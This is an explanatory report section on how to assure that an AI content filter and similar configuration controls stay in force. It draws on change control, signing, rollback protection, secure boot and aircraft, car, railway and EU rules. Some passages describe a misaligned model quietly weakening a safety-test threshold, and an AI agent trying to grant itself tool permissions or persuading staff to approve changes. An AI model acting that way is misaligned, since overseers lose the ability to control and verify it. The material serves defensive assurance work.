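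The evidence for the claim about access is the list of accounts with permission to edit the filter, along with failed attempts to edit it from other accounts. The list is likely to leave out people and AI agents that can change the filter indirectly. A cloud administrator may be able to grant herself permission to edit the policy file, and an engineer or AI agent that controls the software for installing updates can replace the whole gateway. The case must either count them as authorised or show what stops them. Signed policy files and tighter access controls can shorten the list.

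The shop can only partly meet the requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. The gateway code that reads *t*, compares it with *s* and withholds the reply may be a few hundred lines long, and an engineer can check all of it. The classifier may contain millions of learned numbers, which nobody can check in the same way, so its accuracy has to be established by testing. But persistence depends mostly on the gateway, as long as the classifier's file stays the same.

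Testing is much weaker evidence that no bypass exists. Anderson discusses "tiger teams", groups who try to break into a system to assess its security. No team was known to have failed at the time, but Anderson argues that a failure would leave the system's security unknown. The shop therefore needs an argument from the system's design, which failed attempts to get around the filter can only supplement.

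Common Criteria's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) for smart cards and similar devices* (2014) shows what such an argument can look like. It uses "self-protection" to mean security functions' ability to resist outside manipulation, and "non-bypassability" to mean that they are always invoked and nobody can circumvent them. An earlier version of the standard explicitly linked similar requirements to the reference monitor. Testers mostly cannot observe these properties through the product's interfaces, so the developer has to explain how the design achieves them. This includes listing interfaces that might bypass the security functions and explaining why each one does not. The shop could write a similar explanation for every route by which the model's text leaves its cloud account.

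In describing the reference monitor, Anderson assumes that the computer identifies its users correctly and that its hardware, communications and physical security are sound. The monitor would not stop a thief with an administrator's password from raising the shop's threshold, even if the gateway had no flaws.

### Noticing a change and responding to it

If the shop relies on detection, it needs evidence of how long detection takes. It can get this by deliberately changing the threshold and timing how long someone takes to act. Sending an alert is only part of the process, as Knight's 97 unread emails show.

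A detector's greatest weakness is that the change it is meant to catch may also disable it. An intruder with administrator rights might raise the threshold and switch off logging in the same session. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that a logging system cannot, by definition, detect gaps in its own logs. The shop could run the checker from a separate account and have it report every hour, even when nothing has changed, so that staff notice if the reports stop.

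If the checker compares settings once an hour and the gateway can take ten minutes to stop after an alarm, a change could go uncorrected for up to 70 minutes. At 600 replies an hour, customers would receive up to 700 replies without an effective filter. If one reply in 1,000 would ordinarily be violent, each incident would produce less than one violent reply on average. That estimate would be much too low if someone removed the filter to get violent replies, because they would then ask for them.

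More generally, if detection takes at most *d*, the response takes at most *r*, and *n* unapproved changes occur during the period, the control is out of force for at most *n*(*d* + *r*). The top claim is that K works throughout T, which allows no such gap. Unless the shop can prevent every unapproved change, it has to add an exception, such as "for at most 70 minutes after an unapproved change". Whether the exception is acceptable depends on the system. For an agent that transfers money, even one unchecked action may be unacceptable, and detection cannot make up for weak access control.

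The safe response for the shop is to fail closed. The gateway would stop sending the model's replies and give customers a phone number instead. To test this, staff could delete the policy file, stop the classifier and enter an invalid threshold, one at a time.

These tests can miss an exception that someone added to keep the service running. For example, the gateway might release a reply unchecked if the classifier takes more than two seconds to score it. The filter would then fail open whenever the classifier was busy, and an attacker could cause this by sending many requests. Under a stricter Common Criteria rule for smart cards, no function may be available while the parts that protect it are inactive, including during start-up and power-saving. If the shop's gateway followed this rule, it would serve no customers until it had loaded the policy file and the classifier was running.

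Failing closed is not always safe, as when CrowdStrike's update crashed computers. Stopping a chat assistant does little harm compared with stopping a hospital monitor, so the assurance case has to justify how the system responds to a removed or altered control in its particular deployment.

### A change procedure that can refuse

An approval procedure would probably have recorded Uber's and Volvo's technical reasons for switching off Volvo's braking without making the test cars any safer. To show that P is better than this, the shop needs written acceptance criteria, test results for each change and, ideally, records of proposals it rejected.

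Even a procedure with clear criteria can approve the removal of a control in small steps. Suppose the filter caught 99.6% of violent replies in January, and P allows any change that lowers this figure by up to 0.3 percentage points. Three permitted changes could reduce it to 98.7%, below the 99% in the top claim. The shop can prevent this by comparing each proposal with the January baseline and refusing any that would take the rate below 99%. Similarly, IPA, the Japanese agency that publishes guidance for the country's Common Criteria scheme, says developers who make repeated changes must confirm that neither the change since the last version nor the total change since the original certification has an impact.

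Common Criteria certification also separates the party that proposes a change from the party that decides how serious it is. Under the 2004 rules, the developer analyses the effects of a change and submits a report to the authority that oversees the evaluation. If the authority agrees that the change is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing and publishes a summary. If the change is major, independent evaluators must examine the product again, though they can reuse results for unaffected parts. The new version then becomes the baseline for later changes. The 2004 rules are no longer current, but *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, offers the same two routes and cites a 2024 version of the international requirements.

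The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is major. Common Criteria warns that a change to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on assurance, or none. The European Commission's (2025) rules for the EU's Common Criteria-based scheme define a major change as any change to the product or its environment that may adversely affect the assurance in the certificate. By that definition, any increase in the shop's threshold would be major, even though changing it from 0.5 to 0.9 replaces only one character. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment in the policy file would normally be minor.

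P also depends on the tests that the shop repeats. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how a misaligned AI model that helps write its developer's software could loosen a threshold in the code that scores safety tests. The edit might pass code review because it is small and the people checking it trust the model's work. Later models would then face a weaker test. The external reviewers gave this kind of scenario low to moderate but rising plausibility. A person could also make the same edit by mistake. The shop should therefore include its 5,000 test prompts and the scoring code in the approved baseline. Otherwise, P could approve a weaker filter because the test had also been weakened.

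### Expiry dates, triggers and cases that update themselves

A control can persist while the protection it provides gets worse. If customers learn to ask for violence in slang that the classifier does not recognise, the filter may catch far fewer than 99 in 100 violent replies even though no setting has changed. The Common Criteria route for minor changes does not address this problem, because it covers only the effects of changes to the product, not attacks discovered since the original certificate. The European Commission has a separate provision under which an unchanged product may need a new assessment when threats change. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

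An assurance case can deal with gradual change through an expiry date and sudden change through re-evaluation triggers. The shop's case might expire after twelve months. Besides a new model version or threshold, its triggers could include a new route to customers or the discovery of a phrasing that gets past the classifier. An expiry date is useful even with a good list of triggers, because it forces someone to look for changes that nobody thought to list.

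Google DeepMind intended its scheming case to cover immediate successors of the evaluated model within four months. The reviewers considered this limit too informal because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. They also noted that developers are trying to give models better planning and more awareness of their situation. DeepMind's case relied on the model lacking these abilities, so ordinary product progress could invalidate it before the four months ended.

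*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for automatically updating the assurance case for software that changes its own configuration while running. Engineers write part of the case before deployment. Each time the software selects a new configuration, it checks that configuration against the requirements and generates the evidence needed to complete the case.

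One of their prototypes controls an unmanned underwater vehicle that measures the ocean with several sensors. When a sensor slows down or fails, the software can change the vehicle's speed and switch sensors on or off. For every ten metres travelled, the vehicle must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules. If the software cannot find a suitable configuration within two seconds, it stops the vehicle. In the same situation, the second prototype, a currency trading system, skips the step that places orders.

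The shop could similarly let its gateway adjust the threshold, provided that each new value passed an automatic run of the 5,000 prompts. If no value passed, the gateway would stop. Routine changes would not have to wait for the auditor, but the automatic check would then be part of P, and anyone who could edit its pass mark could weaken the filter. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the requirements are correct. A program can count how many of the stored prompts the filter handles properly, but the count would not show that customers had started writing differently.

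### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly what supports one's own argument. The shop's engineers might collect evidence that the policy file is well protected and never ask whether the gateway can ignore it.

Some AI researchers have similar doubts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* discusses Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper replies that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that the criticism applies to "paper safety", in which the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not help a reader tell a proper safety case from paper safety.

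A more practical answer is to have other people attack the case. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case tried to show that the system was not safe, an approach they credit to Leveson herself. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the review and could comment on a draft.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so early opinions would not influence the group. Over the following weeks, the team checked the argument's logic, worked out how the model could cause harm, and recorded defeaters against each part of the case. It also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments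 that DeepMind's evidence did not justify its conclusion.

To weigh a piece of evidence *E* for a claim *C*, the reviewers asked whether *E* was more likely if *C* was true than if it was false. A ratio expresses the same comparison:

P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

A ratio well above 1 means the evidence supports the claim, while a ratio of 1 means it has no bearing on the claim. The reviewers judged the strength of the evidence in words because they considered numerical estimates too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. Nine of the eleven tests of the model's awareness of its situation checked essentially the same thing, which was whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task, so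 their results were worth much less than nine independent ones.

The ratio also helps to check evidence for persistence. Let *C* be the claim that the shop's threshold is still 0.5, and *E* an hourly report of no change. If the checker reads the value in memory, never raises a false alarm and misses one change in 50, the ratio is 1 / 0.02 = 50, which is strong support. If the checker reads only the policy file, it will report no change even when someone has changed the threshold through the environment variable. The ratio for that kind of change is 1, so months of clean reports add no support.

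The first two counter-cases challenged DeepMind's use of tests to show that the model lacked dangerous abilities, and its reliance on human oversight. The third was that tests of a product cannot justify deployment without assurance about the organisation and its processes. Its four strands concern the integrity of the tests, the organisation's governance, its safety culture and configuration management. Without assured change control and regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change), evidence for one version guarantees nothing about a slightly changed version.

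How much evidence carries over depends on the change δ. If the shop kept the classifier's scores from January, it can calculate the catch rate at a threshold of 0.51 without running the model again, because the replies and their scores are the same. If it replaces the model with a newer version, the old scores are for replies the new model might never write, so the shop has to repeat the test. An assurance case can state such rules in advance, so engineers do not have to decide during each change whether January's evidence still counts.

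The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's case had important gaps as a basis for deciding whether to deploy, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. They attributed the gaps to the field's immaturity rather than to DeepMind.

The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious defeaters in a case written by capable people. It is less clear how anyone would know that a search was complete. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of the problems on first reading, so a weaker team might have missed some. A team that found nothing would be in much the same position as Anderson's unsuccessful tiger team. Review time is also a problem for systems that change quickly. This review took three months, and DeepMind expected its case to cover new models for only four months.

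## What do safety standards and product laws require of configuration data?

Aircraft makers, carmakers and railways often put the same software into many products and use data to adapt it to each one. Two engines of the same design may need different sensor corrections, and every signalling computer needs a description of its stretch of track. A wrong value can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code, so safety standards in these industries also set requirements for the data, and EU product laws now cover some kinds of settings. Most of these rules would also suit AI safety settings, except those that depend on working out everything a setting can do.

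### Parameter data in aircraft

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. It grades safety-related software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effects would be minor. *AC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells applicants to meet every objective the standard sets for their software's level.

DO-178C uses the term "parameter data item" for data that changes how a program behaves without changing the program itself. The software's requirements must define the structure of the data file and the attributes of each element, such as its permitted range. In an unofficial paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), an industry user group, explains two objectives for checking the file. Under the first, the file must contain every element that the requirements define and nothing else, and each value must be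 correct and consistent with the others. Under the second, which doesn't apply at level D, developers need evidence that they checked every element, such as a table that links each element to a test and its result.

The online shop would benefit from applying the second objective. Its policy file might contain the violence threshold and a time limit after which the gateway releases replies unchecked. A report that covered tests of only the threshold would not meet the objective.

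The requirements for changing a configuration file depend on when the manufacturer fills it in. If the file is complete before certification, the manufacturer must analyze the impact of any change, repeat the verification and obtain a new certification, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020). But some values don't exist by then. The paper's example is an engine controller with a pressure sensor that the factory calibrates individually. A sensor error can make the engine flame out, so the software is level A, but there could be thousands of different correction files, too many to certify in advance. The certification instead covers the size of the correction table and the range of its values. The factory then loads each controller's file and checks it during the product's acceptance test, under an approved process.

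A range check alone would not be enough. The same paper describes flight control data that the software checks for validity when an aircraft maker loads it, and warns that a wrong value within the valid range could still affect safety. Similarly, a gas detector's calibration constant could be half its correct value and still look plausible.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software also says that an airline or other user may change parameter data freely only if the change has no adverse effect on safety, the aircraft's operational capabilities, the crew's workload, the fixed parts of the software or any mechanism that protects them. Microsoft lets any customer loosen a violence filter so that it stops only high-severity content. If an application relied on that filter for safety, the threshold would not qualify as data a user may change freely.

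### Calibration data in cars

The equivalent standard for cars is ISO 26262, and its sixth part, published by ISO (2018), has an annex on software configuration. In ISO 26262, "configuration data" controls how engineers build the software, so changing it requires a rebuild. "Calibration data" supplies values after the build, so it is closer to an AI filter's threshold.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to specify calibration data's valid values, purpose, range, units and dependencies on other values, and to give the data a safety grade from A to D, where D is the most demanding. The data takes the highest grade of any software safety requirement it could violate, so a carmaker can't treat a value as minor if setting it wrong would defeat a major safety function. By the same reasoning, the shop's policy file needs as much scrutiny as the filter it controls.

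Before production, engineers have to show that the released values match their specification and that the software works safely with them. New values need this evidence even when the code stays the same. For configuration data, the annex allows engineers to instead verify the software across a range of permitted configurations and then show that a particular configuration lies within that range. Renesas, a chipmaker whose customers configure its software, describes this approach as one of its options.

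The annex also covers unintended changes, such as memory corruption. It highly recommends plausibility checks on calibration data at every grade. It recommends storing a second copy for comparison and using error-detecting codes at grades A to C, and highly recommends both at D. These measures would not necessarily stop a deliberate change, because someone with the right tool could write a plausible value to both copies and recalculate the code.

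### Application data in railways and industry

Railway signalling software has a generic part, which the supplier develops once, and application data, which describes the points, signals and routes at one location. EN 50128, the European railway software standard that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, sets out a separate development process for the data. Engineers specify the installation's requirements, prepare the data under a written plan, test it together with the generic software, and have the result validated and assessed. Moving a signal requires new data and new tests, but the generic software can stay the same.

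Correct data may not stay loaded. In October 2017 a signalling computer on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales restarted automatically and failed to reload the temporary speed limits. The next morning four trains ran without them, and one approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that a display had wrongly shown the limits as loaded, and that the system's designer had expected signallers to use this display as an independent check. An AI operator could make the same mistake by relying on a settings page to check that its filter is active.

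IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, includes guidance on systems that engineers adapt through data. It scales the work to how much the data can change. Picking one of three alarm limits requires much less checking than writing logic in a special-purpose language, even if engineers call both tasks configuration.

### A safety controller's signature

Industrial safety controllers offer a simple way to check whether anything has changed since acceptance, which Siemens calls a collective F-signature and Rockwell Automation calls a safety signature. For example, a metal press may have a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when a hand breaks one. A parameter sets how long a beam must be broken before the press stops.

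1. An engineer finishes the safety program and sets the delay to 20 milliseconds.
2. The system calculates a signature, say 8A3F21C7, from the program and its parameters.
3. The engineer loads this version into the controller and tests whether the press stops in time.
4. The person who accepts the press writes the signature in the acceptance record, beside the test results.
5. A year later, an inspector reads the signature from the controller and compares it with the record.

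If a technician had raised the delay to 500 milliseconds because the press kept stopping, the signatures would differ. The inspector would need the archived program to find out what had changed. To keep the new delay, the plant would have to repeat the relevant tests and record a new signature. Rockwell's controllers also block edits to the safety program while a signature exists, so a technician has to delete the signature first.

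Checking the signature links the test results to the version that is running, and the inspector doesn't need to understand the program. But the signature must be read from the controller, because an engineer's laptop may hold the approved program and signature while the controller runs something else.

The signature also covers only the data used to calculate it. It may not cover a value that an operator enters on a panel during production, or a setting stored in the light curtain. Microsoft's request headers would create the same gap for an AI filter, because an application could name a weaker filter in a header without changing a signature over the deployment's settings.

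How well a signature resists deliberate tampering depends on how it is calculated. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a common error-detecting code, has 2³² possible values, so a random change has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the signature the same. But the calculation uses no secret, and anyone who can freely choose four bytes of the file can make the result equal any value they like. A cryptographic hash prevents this. Neither method helps if an attacker controls the software that reports the result, as the Triton attackers might have done.

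### Machinery that records changes to its settings

The EU's new Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information easily accessible at all times (Council of the European Union, 2023). The machine must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, and of any modification of the software or its configuration. Including legitimate changes is sensible, because the people who made the changes in the Knight, CrowdStrike, Buncefield and Uber cases had permission to make them.

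Control systems must also log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale. The log must cover the five years after each upload. It is only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this provision doesn't give a customer or an insurer a right to see it.

The regulation prohibits potentially hazardous changes to settings or rules, whether an operator or the machine itself makes them, including while the machine is learning. Recording such a change is therefore not enough. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment.

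The regulation does allow a machine to run with a protective device disabled when the work requires it, for example during maintenance. The mode selector must then do four things at once:

- disable all other modes
- allow hazardous functions only while someone keeps operating a control
- allow them only in reduced-risk conditions
- prevent anyone from starting them by acting on the machine's sensors

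If a selector cannot do all four, it must activate other protective measures. The shop could apply the same idea by restricting annotate-only mode to test accounts and ending it whenever the engineer stops renewing it, which would make the mode much harder to leave on by accident.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a summary by the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP. CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), signed by five industry associations, asked the European Commission to delay the provisions on corruption and logging to 11 December 2027. The associations did not expect the supporting technical standards until late 2026 and estimated compliance costs of over €1 million for each platform architecture. When the certification company Nemko published Nemko Digital's *EU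 Machinery Regulation*, the Commission had not yet decided on the request.

### Connected products and vehicles

The December 2027 date comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. A product must protect its programs, data and configuration against changes the user has not authorised, and must report any corruption. It must also record security-related activity, including changes to data and functions. According to Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, the full requirements apply to new products from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, but this is separate from the requirement that products report corruption.

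The Act mainly protects the user from other people. If the shop bought a filter as a product and loosened it, the shop, as the user, would have authorised the change. Users can also opt out of the recording. An assurance case therefore can't rely on the Act to show that an operator keeps in place a control that protects its customers.

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers vehicle software updates, which it defines to include changes to configuration parameters. Before each update, the manufacturer has to assess whether it affects anything that the vehicle's approval depends on. The EU has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

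The regulation also introduced a software identification number for each approved system. For example, steering comes under UN Regulation 79, so its software number is the R79SWIN. An inspector can read the number through a standard electronic interface. If the vehicle doesn't store the number, the manufacturer declares the software versions to the authorities. The manufacturer must protect the number from unauthorised modification and issue a new one when a software change requires a new or extended approval.

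Unlike a safety controller's signature, this number is a label that the manufacturer assigns. If someone alters the steering software without changing the number, an inspector will still read the approved one. Manufacturers must therefore also keep data for checking the integrity of each software version. An AI provider's model name has the same weakness. Without a hash or similar check, it identifies only what the provider intended to run.

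### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A change to such a system counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's legal obligations.

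Suppose a provider assesses a hiring tool with score thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5. An employer that moved the threshold within that range would be making a planned change, much as a carmaker can choose a configuration from a verified range. Setting the threshold to 0.9 could be a substantial modification if that made the tool less accurate than the Act requires.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. AI in machinery will mostly come under the Machinery Regulation instead, through further rules that must also apply by 2 August 2028. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers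 of older systems therefore have a reason to classify changes as minor, so a reviewer should look for settings changes that together amount to a new design.

One part of the July regulation already applies to configuration-based controls. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited providers from selling AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have reasonable safeguards. The European Union's examples include prompt design, runtime guardrails and content filters. Providers must consider foreseeable ways of getting around these safeguards "without significant technical modification". A filter that any customer could switch off in a settings menu would probably not be enough by itself.

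Both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act exclude systems made exclusively for military use, so neither would provide evidence about an AI model on a classified military network.

### What carries over to AI

Identification and change control apply to system prompts almost unchanged. The shop can calculate a hash of a system prompt as easily as a plant can calculate the signature of a safety program, and it can refuse to run a prompt that nobody has approved. Predicting the effect of an approved value is harder, and how much harder depends on the kind of setting.

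| Practice | Filter threshold | Tool permissions | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the exact value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detect any change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit it to approved values | Yes, with a range | Yes, with a list | Yes, by approving each text |
| Verify the effect of every permitted value | Mostly | Only which tools are available | No, only by sampling |

The carmakers' method of verifying a range works well for thresholds. The shop's gateway would withhold every reply at a threshold *t* of 0.3 that it withholds at 0.5, so lowering *t* never reduces the number of violent replies the filter catches. If the shop shows that the filter catches at least 99% of violent replies at 0.5, every value from 0.3 to 0.5 also meets that target on the same test. The filter blocks the most harmless replies at 0.3, so the shop should measure how many it blocks at that value. Two tests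 therefore cover the whole range, as long as the model and the classifier stay the same.

The shop can only partly verify tool permissions. It can check that an agent has access to the order database and not to the payment system, but it cannot list everything the agent might do with the order database, particularly in combination with its other tools.

No such ordering exists for prompts. A 200-word prompt with only two options for each word would have 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, versions, and testing one wouldn't establish limits on how another behaves. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details such as spacing and punctuation, and the accuracy of one model, Llama 2 13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points. Current models are probably less fragile, but a small edit can still have a large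 effect when it changes the meaning. For example, adding "always give the customer a direct answer" could weaken an instruction elsewhere not to give dosage advice.

Under DO-178C, developers may verify a parameter file separately from the program only if, among other conditions, they can verify all the program behaviour that results from the file's contents. Otherwise they must verify the two together. A system prompt does not meet that condition, so the shop should test the prompt and the model as a single item and repeat the full set of tests after any edit to either. Even then, the tests would cover only a sample of the behaviour that the new prompt can produce.

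## How can unauthorised changes be prevented?

Suppose an engineer at the online shop, tired of complaints about blocked crime novels, changes the threshold in the policy file from 0.5 to 0.9 without asking anyone. The edit has no effect until the file reaches the server and the gateway loads it, so the shop has several chances to stop it. For each mechanism the shop uses to prevent such edits from taking effect, the assurance case has to name the people who can still make the change.

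### Signing the policy file

A digital signature shows who approved a file and whether anyone has edited it since. The approver computes the signature from the file using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create a new one.

Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* documents how an open-source program, which other software consults about what to allow, loads a signed policy:

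1. The approver lists every file in the policy package with its hash, and signs the list.
2. The running program downloads the package and checks the signature with a public key it already holds.
3. It checks that the package contains exactly the listed files, and recalculates each hash.
4. If everything matches, it activates the new policy without restarting. Otherwise it keeps its existing policy and reports the failure.

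If the shop's gateway worked this way, the engineer's edit would fail at step 3, because a file containing 0.9 has a different hash. Putting the new hash in the list would invalidate the signature. Signing therefore stops anyone who can write to the file store but lacks the private key, including an intruder with a stolen storage password.

Whoever holds the private key can sign any threshold. Someone who controls the program's settings may not need the key, because Open Policy Agent activates an unsigned package if its settings don't require a signature. The approved baseline must therefore include the signature requirement and the public key. Developers could easily miss a fault in the signature checking, because the commands they use to test policies before release do not check signatures.

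The mathematics behind a signature scheme may also prove weak during a system's life. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Other post-quantum schemes can still be weak. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though it affects no production systems. The shop's case should name its signature scheme and list any published weakness in it as a trigger for re-evaluation.

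### Blocking older signed versions

Suppose the shop signed a trial policy with a threshold of 0.9 last autumn, before the January tests. The engineer could reinstall that file, and its signature would still be valid because nobody has altered it. A package for Open Policy Agent can include the time of signing, but the program does not use it for verification, so the signature check alone would accept the old policy.

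The Update Framework's *Security*, which describes a design for protecting software updates, calls this a rollback attack. The gateway can prevent it by storing the highest version number it has accepted and rejecting any file with a lower number. If the trial policy is version 3 and January's is version 7, the engineer's attempt fails.

This rule would also stop the shop from returning to an older version after a faulty but harmless update. Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a security counter separate from the ordinary version number. Developers increase the counter only when a release fixes a security flaw, and the device then blocks releases from before the increase. The shop could similarly increase its counter only when it retires an unsafe policy.

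Anyone who can reset the stored number can defeat this protection. A new copy of the gateway has no record of earlier files, so a cloud administrator could delete the existing copy, build another and give it the trial policy. To prevent this, the shop would have to keep the number somewhere the administrator cannot edit.

An attacker who controls the download server can also block new files, which keeps the gateway on a policy the shop has since tightened. The Update Framework counters this by making trust expire unless someone renews it. An attacker with a stolen signing key could instead issue a policy with a very high version number, and the gateway would reject every genuine update as too old.

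### Secure boot

The engineer could leave the policy file unchanged and install a modified gateway that skips the signature check. To prevent this, another component must check the gateway before it runs, and that component must itself be checked. Secure boot starts this chain of checks in the firmware, the software built into a computer's mainboard.

*Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), explains that the firmware holds a list of trusted start-up programs and a list of forbidden ones. Of the programs it checks, the firmware blocks any that are on the forbidden list or on neither list. It checks the bootloader, which usually checks the core of the operating system before starting it. Changing either list requires a signature from an authorised key, and only the holder of a "platform key", usually the computer's manufacturer, can change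 which keys can authorise changes.

The chain often stops at the operating system, so the shop has to extend it to the gateway. On Windows, the shop could use App Control for Business, which lets a computer run only the programs that an organisation's policy allows. According to Microsoft's *Use signed policies to protect App Control for Business against tampering*, a computer with a signed policy fails to start if an administrator tampers with the policy or replaces it with a lower version. This protection requires Secure Boot and begins only after the first restart.

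On such a server, the engineer's modified gateway would not run. Microsoft's *Remove App Control for Business policies* describes two ways to remove the policy. Someone with the signing key can replace it with one that permits removal, and someone with access to the firmware menu can turn off Secure Boot. On a rented virtual machine, Secure Boot is often controlled by a setting in the cloud account.

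Attackers have also found flaws in secure boot. Some manufacturers shipped computers with test keys that had become public. The BlackLotus malware exploited a Windows flaw that left machines showing Secure Boot as active and enforcing, even though the bootloader could no longer access the lists of allowed and blocked software. A status message on an affected machine was therefore poor evidence, which is one reason outside reviewers may want remote attestation.

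### Separating proposal from approval

A signature can enforce a review rule like the one someone circumvented at xAI, as long as the people who propose changes cannot use the signing key. At the shop, the engineer would submit the new threshold with test results, and a colleague would sign the file only if the change met the criteria in procedure P. The gateway would not load an unsigned file.

Microsoft says that changing a signed App Control policy requires both administrator rights and access to the organisation's signing process. An organisation can give these to two different people, so that neither can change the policy alone.

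One approver with one key is still a weak point, so The Update Framework recommends requiring several signatures. Suppose three managers have keys and any two must sign. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two is

3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The shop can also keep working if one manager loses a key. But the advantage largely disappears if all three keys are on the same laptop.

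SUSE's *Secure supply chain* allows several people to sign the same policy, whereas Open Policy Agent currently accepts only one signature. With Open Policy Agent, the shop would have to collect approvals before a signing service adds the signature, but whoever runs that service could sign without those approvals.

The number of required signatures can itself be changed. Foundries.io's update service for connected devices requires two signatures for production updates by default, but someone with the service's root key could reduce this to one with the command *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*. The assurance case therefore has to cover the root key too. Requiring more signatures doesn't help if the approvers collude or sign without reading what they approve.

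### Switches that block writing

A hardware write-protect switch disables the circuit that writes to a memory chip. If the shop kept its policy file on such a chip, a remote engineer could not save the new threshold, even with every password. Someone would have to go to the machine and move the switch. The lock tab on an SD card is much weaker because it relies on the card reader to detect the tab and block writes.

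A switch offers no protection if someone leaves it in the wrong position, as apparently happened with the key on the safety controller in the Triton attack. An attacker can also change the threshold in memory or make the gateway read a different file.

The shop cannot install a switch in a rented cloud server, but firmware can provide some of the same protection. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) addresses a flaw that let an attacker with administrator rights replace updated Windows files with older, vulnerable ones. One remedy is a signed policy that blocks the old files and is locked to the computer by a value in its firmware. If someone removes the policy or installs an older one, the computer does not start. The lock remains after the disk is reformatted, but someone can remove it after turning off Secure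 Boot.

### Denying an AI agent write access

Suppose the shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints, and a policy file lists the tools the agent may use. If the agent tries to add the refund tool to the list, the operating system should block the change, because the shop runs the agent under an account that cannot write to the file. The agent might then try to change the policy through the program that enforces it. By default, Open Policy Agent does not let the programs that query it modify a policy it has loaded from a package. But it can also save a copy of the policy to disk for use at start-up, so the shop has to keep the agent out of that folder too.

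These measures stop direct edits, but an agent that can release code or use an administrator's account could still get around them. An agent without such access could propose the change and persuade a busy employee to sign it. The shop can safely let an agent propose changes only if a person examines them and the agent cannot access the signing key.

### Where the control sits

All of these mechanisms depend on whoever attempts the change having less than full control of the system. They can protect the shop from its engineer, an intruder or an AI agent, but they give the provider and the public much less protection when the shop itself makes the change.

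Microsoft states in its security criteria for Windows that administrators control a device's security and "can disable security features". It promises to fix some ways of bypassing application control, but not those that require administrator rights. Signed policies still make tampering harder and more noticeable, but Microsoft does not present them as a firm barrier against the machine's owner.

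Software alone cannot prevent unauthorised changes by an operator that has full control of the computer. The operator can change the gateway's signature check in memory so that it always succeeds. A second program that watches the gateway has the same weakness. If the provider encrypts the software, the computer still needs the decryption key to run it, and the operator can look for the key in memory. An operator that holds the model's weights can also copy them to another machine and run them without the gateway. To prevent this, the provider needs something outside the operator's control, such as a trusted execution environment or a server that the operator must contact.

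| | Provider's servers | Operator's environment | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
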